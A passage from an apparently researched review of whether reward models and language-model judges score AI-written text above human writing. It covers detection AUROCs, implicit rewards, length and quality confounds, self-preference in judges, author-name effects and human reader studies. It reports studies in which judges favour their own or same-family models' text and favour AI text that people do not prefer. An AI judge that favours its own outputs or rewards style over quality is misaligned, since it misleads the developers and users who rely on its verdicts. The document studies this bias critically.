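Lee and colleagues also plotted scores for text by two other language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The human and AI scores overlapped less for essays and stories than for biomedical answers. Three other reward models also scored AI stories higher than human ones: two built on Google's Gemma, and FsfairX, which Zhang and colleagues later found to favour bold text. Of the two Gemma models, the larger showed the wider gap.

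A much simpler measure, the log-likelihood of each text under a base model, separated the texts about as well. Its AUROC was 85.5% on the GPT-4 stories and averaged 82.1% over the three domains. GPT-4's texts were therefore more typical than the human ones, so this experiment cannot distinguish a preference for AI text from a preference for typical text.

### How large is the gap?

To turn an AUROC into a distance, one can assume that human and AI scores both follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. If the averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart, then

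$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two random scores varies more than either score does.

An AUROC of 92.8% corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 standard deviations, so about 2% of human stories would score above the average GPT-4 story. An AUROC of 79% corresponds to a gap of 1.1 standard deviations, so about 13% of human texts would score above the AI average. At 51%, the gap is practically zero.

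The bell-curve assumption seems to hold reasonably well here. It implies that about 18% of GPT-4's texts would outscore 99% of the human ones, when applied to stories at 92.8% and to the other two domains at 72%. Lee and colleagues measured 16.7%.

A score gap can be large in standard deviations even when the reward model predicts only a weak human preference. If every AI story scored exactly 0.1 above every human story, the AUROC would be 100%, but the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people choose the AI story only 52.5% of the time. Predicting choices requires the gap in reward points between responses to the same prompt.

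### The detector that learned to rank AI text first

Lee and colleagues report even higher figures, from 96% to 99% on GPT-4's text, for a detector they built by training the reward model further. They trained it on 2,200 examples from HC3, a dataset of questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered. For the Bradley–Terry loss, they treated ChatGPT's answer as the chosen response and the human answer as the rejected one, although nobody had judged which was better. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half the sentences in human answers, and trained the detector to rank these mixtures between the human and AI versions.

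This training raised the average AUROC on GPT-4's text from 79.0% to 97.9%. The 79.0% reflects what the reward model had learned from preference data, while the increase came from a training objective that rewarded it for recognising AI text.

The detector also gave high scores to text by language models that had never gone through RLHF. One of them, OLMo-7B-SFT, had learned only by imitating examples, and the detector's AUROC on its text ranged from 94% to 99%. Because the detector was trained to score AI text above human text, it could have given OLMo's text high scores just by recognising it as AI text. The same result from an ordinary reward model would suggest that imitation alone is enough to produce high-scoring text.

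### Mixed results on a second benchmark

In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed a different detector and compared it with several ordinary reward models, used without further training. They ran the comparison on DetectRL, a benchmark with about 2,000 texts in each of four domains. The AI texts came from GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 70B.

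One of the reward models was the DeBERTa model that Lee and colleagues used. The other two belong to a family called GRM, whose training includes an extra term meant to help them generalise. The table gives the AUROC for each domain, the average, and that average converted to standard deviations.

| Reward model | Academic writing | News | Creative writing | Reviews | Average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
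| DeBERTa | 58.2% | 59.4% | 95.5% | 79.3% | 73.1% | 0.9 |
| GRM, Gemma 2 2B | 33.3% | 63.5% | 70.2% | 37.3% | 51.1% | 0.0 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 45.9% | 43.2% | 66.1% | 26.7% | 45.5% | −0.2 |

As in the earlier results, DeBERTa's AUROC was above 90% for creative writing and much lower for news and academic writing, although the texts and the language models that wrote them were different. The two averages, 73% and 79%, differ partly because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of text.

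The GRM models' scores do depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the text, but their averages are near 50% because each combines gaps in opposite directions. Both models scored AI text above human text in creative writing, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and below it in reviews, by 0.5 to 0.9. The Llama-based model scored a random human review above a random AI one 73% of the time. Creative writing is the only category in which all three reward models favour the same side, so "reward models prefer AI text" describes these results as a whole poorly.

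The gap also depended on which model wrote the text. All three reward models had their highest AUROC for text by GPT-3.5, from 60% to 78%. The Llama-based GRM model scored text by Claude Instant well below human writing, with an AUROC of 37%. This fits Verhoeven and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models can favour the writing of particular language models, and suggests that they don't respond to a single style shared by all AI text.

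These figures may understate the gap for ordinary AI text, because the pooled sets may include AI text that someone later altered. On a separate set of unaltered AI text, the AUROC was 81.9% for DeBERTa and 57.9% and 54.8% for the two GRM models. These correspond to gaps of 1.3, 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, so the GRM models still showed little preference overall.

Liu and colleagues also tested three models from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer family that ranks at the top of the original RewardBench. Average AUROC over the four domains was 71.3% for the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8 standard deviations. It was 68.2% for the Qwen3 8B model (0.7 standard deviations) and 63.5% for the Llama 3.2 3B model (0.5). Strong modern reward models can therefore show a moderate gap, even for text by language models that are now several generations old.

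As in the original study, the larger of two related reward models showed the wider gap. But size cannot be the main factor across families, because the DeBERTa model is the smallest of the six and has the highest average.

### Why the implicit reward favours AI text

Liu and colleagues' detector uses the implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio between the probability an aligned model gives a text and the probability its base model gives it. With the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the detector's average AUROC was 98.0%, far above that of any ordinary reward model in the comparison. This result follows almost directly from how the implicit reward works, so it is weaker evidence that rewards favour AI text than it appears.

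Suppose texts come from some source $q$, which could be human writers or a chatbot. Write $\pi$ for the aligned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for its base model. The average implicit reward of the texts is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

Each KL term measures how badly a model predicts the source. The average is positive if the aligned model predicts the texts better than the base model does, and negative if it does worse. Base models learn to predict large amounts of human writing. Training as an assistant then shifts probability towards the way assistants write, which usually makes the model somewhat worse at predicting everything else. Human writing therefore tends to get a low implicit reward, while text by other chatbots tends to get a high one because chatbots write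 somewhat alike.

For example, suppose the tokens of a 200-token human text have an average log-probability of −3.0 under the base model and −3.2 under the aligned model. The text's implicit reward is 200 × (−0.2) = −40. If a chatbot's answer of the same length averages −2.0 under the base model and −1.2 under the aligned one, its implicit reward is 200 × 0.8 = +160, even though nobody has judged which text is better.

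Results on another benchmark, RAID, fit this explanation. The implicit reward from the Llama pair distinguished text by the chat version of Mistral from human writing with an AUROC of 99.4%, but managed only 62.3% for the base version. For MPT, another open model, the figures were 92.4% and 57.6%. Text by these base models barely differed from human writing on this measure. The gap between aligned and base versions was smaller for Cohere's models, at 92.1% and 87.1%.

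The result is not guaranteed, because the texts come from models outside the pair that supplies the implicit reward, and that pair may not have learned a similar style. With the Gemma 2 2B pair, the AUROC was 97.2% for academic writing but only 68.4% for reviews. With a Qwen3 8B pair, it averaged 74.4% over the four domains.

Length also matters, because Liu and colleagues add up the log-ratios of all tokens. In the example above, doubling the length of the human text without otherwise changing the writing would lower its implicit reward to −80. Accordingly, the score that best separated human from AI text shifted roughly linearly with length. But length does not explain the whole effect. When the researchers averaged over tokens instead, on a benchmark with text by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the AUROC was still 97% to 99%.

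A high implicit reward for AI text is therefore good evidence that aligned models write similarly to each other and differently from the text base models learned from, but it is weak evidence of what people prefer. The theory behind the implicit reward assumes that preference training alone produced the aligned model, but developers usually also train these models by imitation, and the log-ratio includes the effects of both.

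### Human and AI responses to the same prompt

A better test compares a human and an AI response to the same prompt. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, made 560 such pairs from 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* short fiction by award-winning authors. A language model summarised each paragraph. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each used the summary to write a paragraph of the same length in the original author's style.

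The 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the author's paragraph higher in 90.3% of pairs, whereas in the original finding the AI text scored higher in 92.8%. At least one widely used reward model can therefore score human writing above AI writing in a large majority of pairs when the human writers are among the best in the world.

However, the design gave the human writers an advantage. The prompt was based on the human paragraph, so that paragraph matched the requested content, style and length perfectly, while the language models had to work from a summary. A reward model that scores only how well a response fits its prompt would favour the original.

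It is also unclear whether the Skywork model ranked professional authors above AI because of literary quality. The same benchmark includes 150 pairs in which a creative-writing student imitated an award-winning author's paragraph. Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed that the author's version was better, but the model picked it only 34% of the time.

A more recent paper, *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tested reward models on 509 sets of four stories. Each set had one story by an amateur writer from WritingPrompts and three responses to the same prompt by language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A further 624 sets contained only AI stories. In every set, one story counted as the best, and a reward model was correct if it gave that story the highest score. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

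Reward models did considerably worse when the best story was the human one, which Xia and colleagues take as a sign that the models favour AI stories. The drop alone does not prove this. If a reward model picked the best story 45% of the time when it was AI-written and 25% of the time when it was human-written, its accuracy would fall, but it would still choose the human story as often as random guessing would.

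For some reward models, the overall accuracies do point to a preference for AI stories. Across all the sets, QRM's accuracy was 14.9%, and two versions of InternLM2-Reward scored 18.7% and 21.3%. If these models also did worse on the human stories, as reward models generally did, they picked the human story at rates below these figures, and therefore below chance.

The Skywork model that favoured the award-winning authors was 31.0% accurate overall on this test. If it followed the general pattern, it picked the Reddit user's story less than 31% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the professional author's paragraph. Chance is 25% in one test and 50% in the other, so the figures are not directly comparable, but that doesn't explain such a large difference. Much of it is probably due to the skill of the human writers, and some may be due to the newer language models and the prompts taken from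 the authors' paragraphs.

The labels in this benchmark are also weaker than they look. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best of the four in each set and asked annotators, all students of English, to confirm this. They began with 600 sets and dropped the 91 on which the annotators were unsure. Annotators who are only asked to confirm an answer may accept it too easily. This casts doubt on whether the human stories were better, but it doesn't affect how the reward models ranked them.

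### Confounds

Length could produce some of the gap. In Fein and colleagues' tests, a DeBERTa reward model strongly favoured long answers to mathematics problems. If the AI texts in a benchmark are longer than the human ones, such a model will score them higher whatever their style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested ordinary reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that matched in length and had no errors of grammar or fact. The models picked the version that people preferred about as often as guessing would. Those pairs did not compare human writing with AI writing, but the result suggests that reward models depend heavily on surface properties such as length and correctness when they rank creative work. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how the gap for ordinary reward models changes when length is held constant.

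Human texts may also have scored lower because some were cut off. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, a human story and a human news article both stop mid-sentence, while the AI versions are complete. A reward model ought to penalise an unfinished response. But the texts in DetectRL are mostly complete, and the DeBERTa model's AUROC for creative writing was just as high there, so truncation cannot be the main reason for the gap in stories.

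The effect of missing prompts is harder to assess. A reward model learns to score a response to a request, but a detector has only the text. Liu and colleagues leave the prompt empty in their formula for the implicit reward. Without a prompt, an ordinary reward model cannot check whether a text fulfils a request, and it may treat a customer review as a strange reply to an empty prompt. This could move the score gap in either direction, and might partly explain why the GRM models scored human reviews so highly.

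Comparing texts across prompts can hide a gap between AI and human scores. For example, if the AI response to each prompt scores 1 point higher on average than the human one, and each response varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AI response wins 92% of comparisons on the same prompt. If average scores also vary between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC for randomly drawn texts is only 74%. The DeBERTa model's average AUROC of 73% on DetectRL is therefore compatible with a much larger gap on individual prompts. But if human and AI texts cover the same prompts, variation between prompts cannot turn a preference for AI text into an AUROC below 50%, such as the 27% that one GRM model showed for reviews.

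The language models in these studies are old by 2026 standards. The DetectRL texts come from GPT-3.5-generation models, and the newest models in Xia and colleagues' comparison date from 2025. Current models write differently, and their developers have trained them against newer reward models and judges, so the gap could now be wider or narrower.

The most serious confound is quality. A good reward model should score AI text higher when the AI text is better, and GPT-4 may well write a cleaner story than the average Reddit user. The results for award-winning authors fit this explanation, since the gap reversed when the human writing was much stronger. Showing that a reward model favours AI text regardless of quality requires human and AI responses to the same prompts that readers judge to be equally good. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) made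 nearly this comparison for an LLM judge, which scored AI stories higher than human ones even though human raters were almost indifferent between them. None of the studies of ordinary reward models includes such a test.

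## Do language models used as judges show the same preference?

LLM judges usually choose AI-written text over human writing on the same subject, and for product descriptions they do so far more often than people do. Developers use these judges in training, either to label pairs of responses as preference data for a reward model or to provide the reward directly, as in the recent systems from NVIDIA and DeepSeek. A style that the judge favours will therefore tend to raise the reward, even if people are indifferent to it or dislike it.

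### How a judge differs from a reward model

A judge works from written instructions. The prompt typically contains a user's request, two responses marked A and B, and a question about which is better. Researchers can read the verdict from the judge's answer or from the probabilities it gives to the next token being "A" or "B". Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn these probabilities into a score for response A:

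$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}.$$

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the score for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Many judges favour whichever response comes first or last, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders and average the results.

An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, so the order in which responses are presented cannot affect its scores. Those scores also rank all responses to a prompt consistently, whereas a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The wording of the judging instructions can change a judge's verdict, but an ordinary reward model receives no such instructions. A developer can prompt almost any language model to act as a judge without training it to predict people's choices.

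A preference for AI text among judges is therefore only indirect evidence about ordinary reward models, and its size does not carry over to them. The results apply more directly to generative reward models, although these models' extra training could strengthen or weaken the preference.

### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, compared the choices of model judges and people on three kinds of text: descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote their own versions of these texts. The same five models served as judges, and each saw every pair of original and model-written texts in both orders.

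The models wrote from different material in each case. For products, they worked from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For abstracts, they received the rest of the paper and were told to match the original's length, because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long. For films, they received only the title and year, so they relied on what they had learned in training, and their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

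Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked the judges which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, and which film to buy. The product prompt in their 2024 preprint, *AI AI Bias*, told the judge to choose one even if the products were more or less identical in function. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same product, so a judge that considered only the product would have had little reason to favour either.

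For a human baseline, 13 research assistants (six for each kind of text) chose between the versions written by humans and those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did not know which was which and could say they had no preference.

| Text | AI writer | Human assistants chose the AI version | Judges chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
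| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The judges and the assistants differed most on products. All five judges favoured GPT-4's descriptions, choosing them in 77% to 95% of trials, while the assistants mostly preferred the human ones. For abstracts and films, the assistants also leaned towards GPT-4, though less strongly than the judges did. The two groups hardly differed on GPT-3.5's film summaries.

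Suppose a reward model could detect only whether GPT-4 or a person had written a product description. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score GPT-4's version about 2.1 points higher than the person's if it learned from the judges' choices, but roughly half a point lower if it learned from the assistants' choices.

Position bias probably makes the judges' preference for AI text look smaller than it is. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it picks the AI text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9). When judging product descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first one in 73% of trials.

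In the preprint, the researchers also tested product descriptions that GPT-4 wrote without being asked to make them attractive to buyers. Seven of the eight judges in this test still chose GPT-4's version 79% to 96% of the time, so overt salesmanship does not explain the product result. The smallest judge, Qwen1.5 4B, was the exception. It chose GPT-4's descriptions in only 53% to 56% of trials with either prompt, so not every language model shows the preference clearly.

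### Is the preference a bias or a response to better writing?

Yu (2025) raised two main objections in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Laurito and colleagues had compared their experiment to studies of discrimination by identity, but the judges were not told who had written each text, so they may have been responding to surface regularities of style. The AI versions may also have been better, particularly if the human writers were amateurs. Yu suggested repeating the test with expert human writing.

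In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that much of the human writing was already expert, since online sellers often hire professionals and researchers put a lot of work into their abstracts. They accepted that the judges might be responding to an "AI style", but argued that prose style is poor evidence that a product is better. To allow for real differences in quality, they had defined the bias as the amount by which the judges' preference for AI text exceeds people's.

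Whether judges respond to style or to identity makes little difference for training reward models, because a language model would learn to write in the favoured style either way. The objection about quality matters more, and the paper's definition of bias does not fully answer it. Like a reward model, a judge can turn a modest majority preference into a consistent choice. If 61% of people preferred GPT-4's version of each abstract, a judge that always sided with the majority would choose GPT-4's version every time. The judges' figures of 78% for abstracts and 70% for films could therefore reflect people's own preferences, applied more consistently.

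This explanation does not hold for products, where judges and people had opposite preferences. The product descriptions are the experiment's best evidence for a preference that people do not share. But the human data came from six research assistants who were not shopping for anything, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

The researchers' counting method may also have lowered some of the human percentages. The preprint included "no preference" answers in the total. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, people chose the AI version 114 times, the human version 100 times and neither 35 times, which the preprint reports as 46% for AI. Without the undecided answers, it would be 53%. If the published figures were calculated the same way, the human assistants may have been evenly split or slightly in favour of AI where the table shows 49%. A correction of this size would not close the gap for products.

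### Do judges prefer their own text?

A language model used as a judge might favour AI text in general or only its own. The first preference would push all models trained on judges' verdicts in a similar direction, while the second would push each model towards the style of its own judge.

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference using about 33,000 conversations and user votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They compared how often a judge agreed with users who preferred the judge's own response and how often it agreed with users who preferred the other response. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the first group (1,852 of 1,960) and 42.5% of the second (118 of 278). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three judges had a negative difference, meaning that they undervalued their own responses.

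This measure can also show a bias where there is none. Users preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, and most other users might have disagreed with some of the 278 contrary votes. If GPT-4's response were better every time, a perfect judge would always choose it. The judge would then agree with all the users who preferred GPT-4 and none of the others, and the measure would show the largest possible bias.

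Laurito and colleagues' design allows a cleaner test, because the same five models wrote and judged. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt their results from the public data, which contain 21,828 valid trials. A judge that chooses its own text 90% of the time may have no special preference for it, since the other judges may choose that text just as often. Żatuchin therefore split each result into parts:

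$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which judge $j$ chose writer $i$'s text over the human version, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ measures how much the judges as a group favour writer $i$'s text, and $b_j$ measures how much judge $j$ favours AI text in general. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra preference for a judge's own text. The term $e_{ij}$ is noise. With five writers and the same five judges, the estimate of $\gamma$ is the average of the five results for a judge's own text minus the average of the other 20.

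| Text | Judges chose their own model's text | Judges chose other models' text | Extra preference for own text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points | −1.3 to 12.1 |

Across all three kinds of text, the extra preference was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin checked whether chance could produce this by reassigning which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a value at least as large. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Even 5 points would be small compared with the 41 to 59 points that separated the judges from the human assistants on GPT-4's product descriptions.

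The reanalysis also shows that a single comparison can mislead when a judge's choices depend on the order of the texts. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than the other judges chose them. But the order changed its choice for 72% of these descriptions, compared with 26% for the other judges, and this pulled its result towards 50%. Counting only the pairs where a judge made the same choice in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the other judges did.

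Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in whether models share one preference, but anyone can recompute his results from the public data. A more important limit is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Other research has found self-preference in some judges but not others. According to Żatuchin's literature survey, a 2026 study using pairs of equal quality found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own output but still favoured text by models from the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A hiring study described by the University of Maryland (2026) found that language models screening résumés may systematically prefer those they wrote themselves.

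When judges do favour their own answers, style seems to account for much of the preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured this preference on open-ended questions, relative to reference judgements of quality. When both answers in a comparison were rewritten in the same style, the preference fell by a third to a half.

### Human and AI summaries

A study of summaries provides further evidence that judges favour text by other models. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine small judges, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, on summaries of news stories and how-to articles. The human summaries were between 95 and 105 words long, and the researchers asked five language models for summaries of about 100 words, so length should have had little effect. They counted a judge's choice only if it stayed the same when the two summaries were shown in the opposite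 order, and otherwise recorded a tie.

Each of the nine judges rarely chose the human summary. They favoured AI summaries even when the writer was Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the experiment. It seems unlikely that such a small model usually wrote better summaries than people, but the experiment had no human raters, so it cannot rule this out.

Fang and colleagues also measured the overlap in words and phrases between each AI summary and the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. To get high overlap, they had models rephrase the human summary while keeping its longer phrases. For every judge except Gemma 3 1B, the preference for AI summaries was strongest when the two versions shared little wording. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the AI version less than 25% of the time when the overlap was above 0.5. As the texts became more alike, most verdicts became ties in which the judge chose by position.

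Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because any judge has less reason to choose between two texts that are nearly the same. But it does show that the preference depends on how the text reads, since the judges showed little preference for AI summaries that kept most of the human wording.

### Does predictability explain the preference?

Judges might favour AI text because they favour predictable text, and aligned models write more predictably than people do. Wataoka and colleagues proposed this explanation for self-preference. They measured predictability by perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, which is lower for more predictable text. They computed it with the judge itself, whereas typicality is computed with a base model.

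The researchers grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each response. Most of the six open models tested favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than the voters. For most judges, the pattern was much the same whether or not they had written one of the responses. A judge's own text also tends to have low perplexity for that judge, so a general preference for low-perplexity text could look like self-preference.

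The result was similar for newer models from the Llama family. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured self-preference. The evidence is also only correlational, because the analysis did not change predictability while keeping everything else the same. Judges may have preferred predictable responses because they were clearer or more correct.

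Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* whether training that makes a model write more predictably also makes it favour predictable writing as a judge. They used two families of models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published the model at each stage of training. In both families, the base model is trained first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation. OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

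Each model wrote very short stories for ten prompts, which gave 1,389 stories. The researchers measured a story's surprise as the average negative log-likelihood per token, in units called nats, using the base model of the other family. Each model also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. To isolate the effect of predictability, they fitted

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y),$$

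where $p_x$ is the judge's probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is a story's surprise and $\ell$ its length. For this step, they measured surprise with the base model of the family that wrote the stories. A negative $b$ means that the judge favours the more predictable of two equally long stories.

| Model and stage | Surprise of its own stories, compared with the base model's | Change in its chance of choosing a story, as a judge, for each extra nat of surprise |
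|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | – | −5.7 points |
| OLMo-2, imitation | −9.2% | −4.8 points |
| OLMo-2, preference training | −7.0% | −6.4 points |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | −6.9 points |
| Zephyr, base | – | +2.4 points |
| Zephyr, imitation | −24.9% | +2.3 points |
| Zephyr, preference training | −24.0% | +7.6 points |

Training made the stories more predictable, and almost all of the change came from imitation. For Zephyr, average surprise fell from 2.105 to 1.581 nats per token, so a token's typical probability rose from about 12% to 21%.

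Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. OLMo-2's final model favoured them only slightly more than its base model did, and Zephyr's favoured them less than its base model did. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten prompts, and training could have increased the preference by up to 2.7 points on an average pair or about 5 points on the widest pairs.

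These effects are far too small to produce a preference like the one for GPT-4's product descriptions. A difference of one nat per token, which is larger than in about 95% of the pairs, would shift the choices made by OLMo-2's final model by only 7 points. Laurito and colleagues' judges chose GPT-4's descriptions 27 to 45 points more often than an even split. Those judges were larger and read a different kind of text, so predictability may matter more for them, but the results from the two 7-billion-parameter families give little support to the idea that predictability is the main cause.

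The two studies are compatible. Wataoka and colleagues found that fully trained judges tend to favour text they can predict, while Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training after the base model adds to such a preference. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so some of the preference could come from the initial training to predict text. However, the newer experiment cannot separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for later models' writing, because each pair combined stories from two stages of training, and stories from later stages were usually more predictable. It also included no human-written stories.

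Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to solve this problem by having one model write pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, but they could not make enough pairs. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, made them less predictable but also produced stories that contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and thought the more predictable story was better in six of them. A judge that favours predictable text may therefore be avoiding incoherent text, as a human reader would.

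The experiment also shows that a judge's verdict can depend heavily on the question. When the researchers asked which text was better, every model preferred a story to the same words in random order at least 88% of the time. When they asked which was more creative, both base models still passed this test, but every trained model failed. Zephyr's imitation-stage model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. On real pairs of stories, the "creative" question also made the final models favour longer stories and one position more than their base models did.

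### What happens when the judge sees an author's name?

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) found that naming an AI as the author usually lowered a text's score, the opposite of what we would expect if judges favoured AI authors as such. Popov took four documents he had written himself and asked three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which named no author, a person (Sergey or Chen) or an AI (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model rated each version 152 times, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

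GPT and Gemini gave the same documents lower average scores under an AI's name than under the name Sergey or no name, by 0.09 and 0.20 points respectively, but Claude scored them 0.12 points higher. In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by the three models. This time, all three judges gave the same texts lower scores under an AI's name than under a person's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points.

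These average differences are small, but some individual documents show larger ones. Claude Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but scored an extract from a book 0.56 points lower. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the document. Popov had to include the filename in the prompt because the service he used cut off the names of uploaded files. When he tested Claude with the exam answer as an uploaded file, Claude's name lowered the score instead of raising it.

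These results support Yu's suggestion that the judges in Laurito and colleagues' experiment responded to style. Judges often favour text with a human name attached, but when they see no names they tend to choose the AI text. Hiding authorship from a judge would therefore remove the effect of the name but not that of the style.

Popov's second experiment also found signs of self-preference in current models. He looked at the scores judges gave when no author was named, and compared each judge's scores for its own family's texts with the scores expected from how high it scored in general and how high the other judges scored those texts. GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 0.55 points higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. This differs from Żatuchin's result for older models, but it comes from only three judges, and some of the differences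 may reflect each judge's general preferences in writing rather than a preference for its own family's texts.

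## Do human readers prefer the same text?

When general readers don't know who wrote a text, they often choose AI writing over human writing, usually by a modest majority. Readers with literary training mostly choose the human text, unless the AI has been fine-tuned on a particular author's books. Part of the score gap may therefore reflect what many people like, but the preference depends heavily on the genre and the reader.

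### Summaries and poetry

Early evidence that people share a reward model's preference came from summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models against a reward model built from comparisons of summaries. Paid labellers then compared the models' summaries with the post writers' own, without knowing which was which. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Length explained part of the advantage, but after correcting for it, labellers still preferred a larger preference-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time.

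The human summaries were casual notes by forum users, so they were easy to improve on. The labellers also came from the group whose choices had trained the reward model. Their judgements are good evidence that the training achieved its aim, but weaker evidence of what other readers prefer.

Poetry is a harder test because the human texts can be famous. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, using a seven-point scale. Five of the poems were by well-known poets, and ChatGPT wrote the other five in the style of such poets. According to a press release on Nature Asia, the 230 readers who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems more highly than the human ones.

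Across all 696 readers, the AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and each had a higher average than every human poem. Their largest advantage was in rhythm, and they scored about the same as the human poems for originality. Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. In his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed that the poems were any good. Both views could be right, since most people in a companion experiment read poetry a few times a year at most, and a poem can please such readers without impressing a critic. There were only five poems on each side, so the result also depends on which poems the researchers used.

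### Fiction for general readers and trained writers

In the most informative experiment on fiction, two kinds of reader compared the same pairs of texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words for $75 each, every one in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated excerpts from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated.

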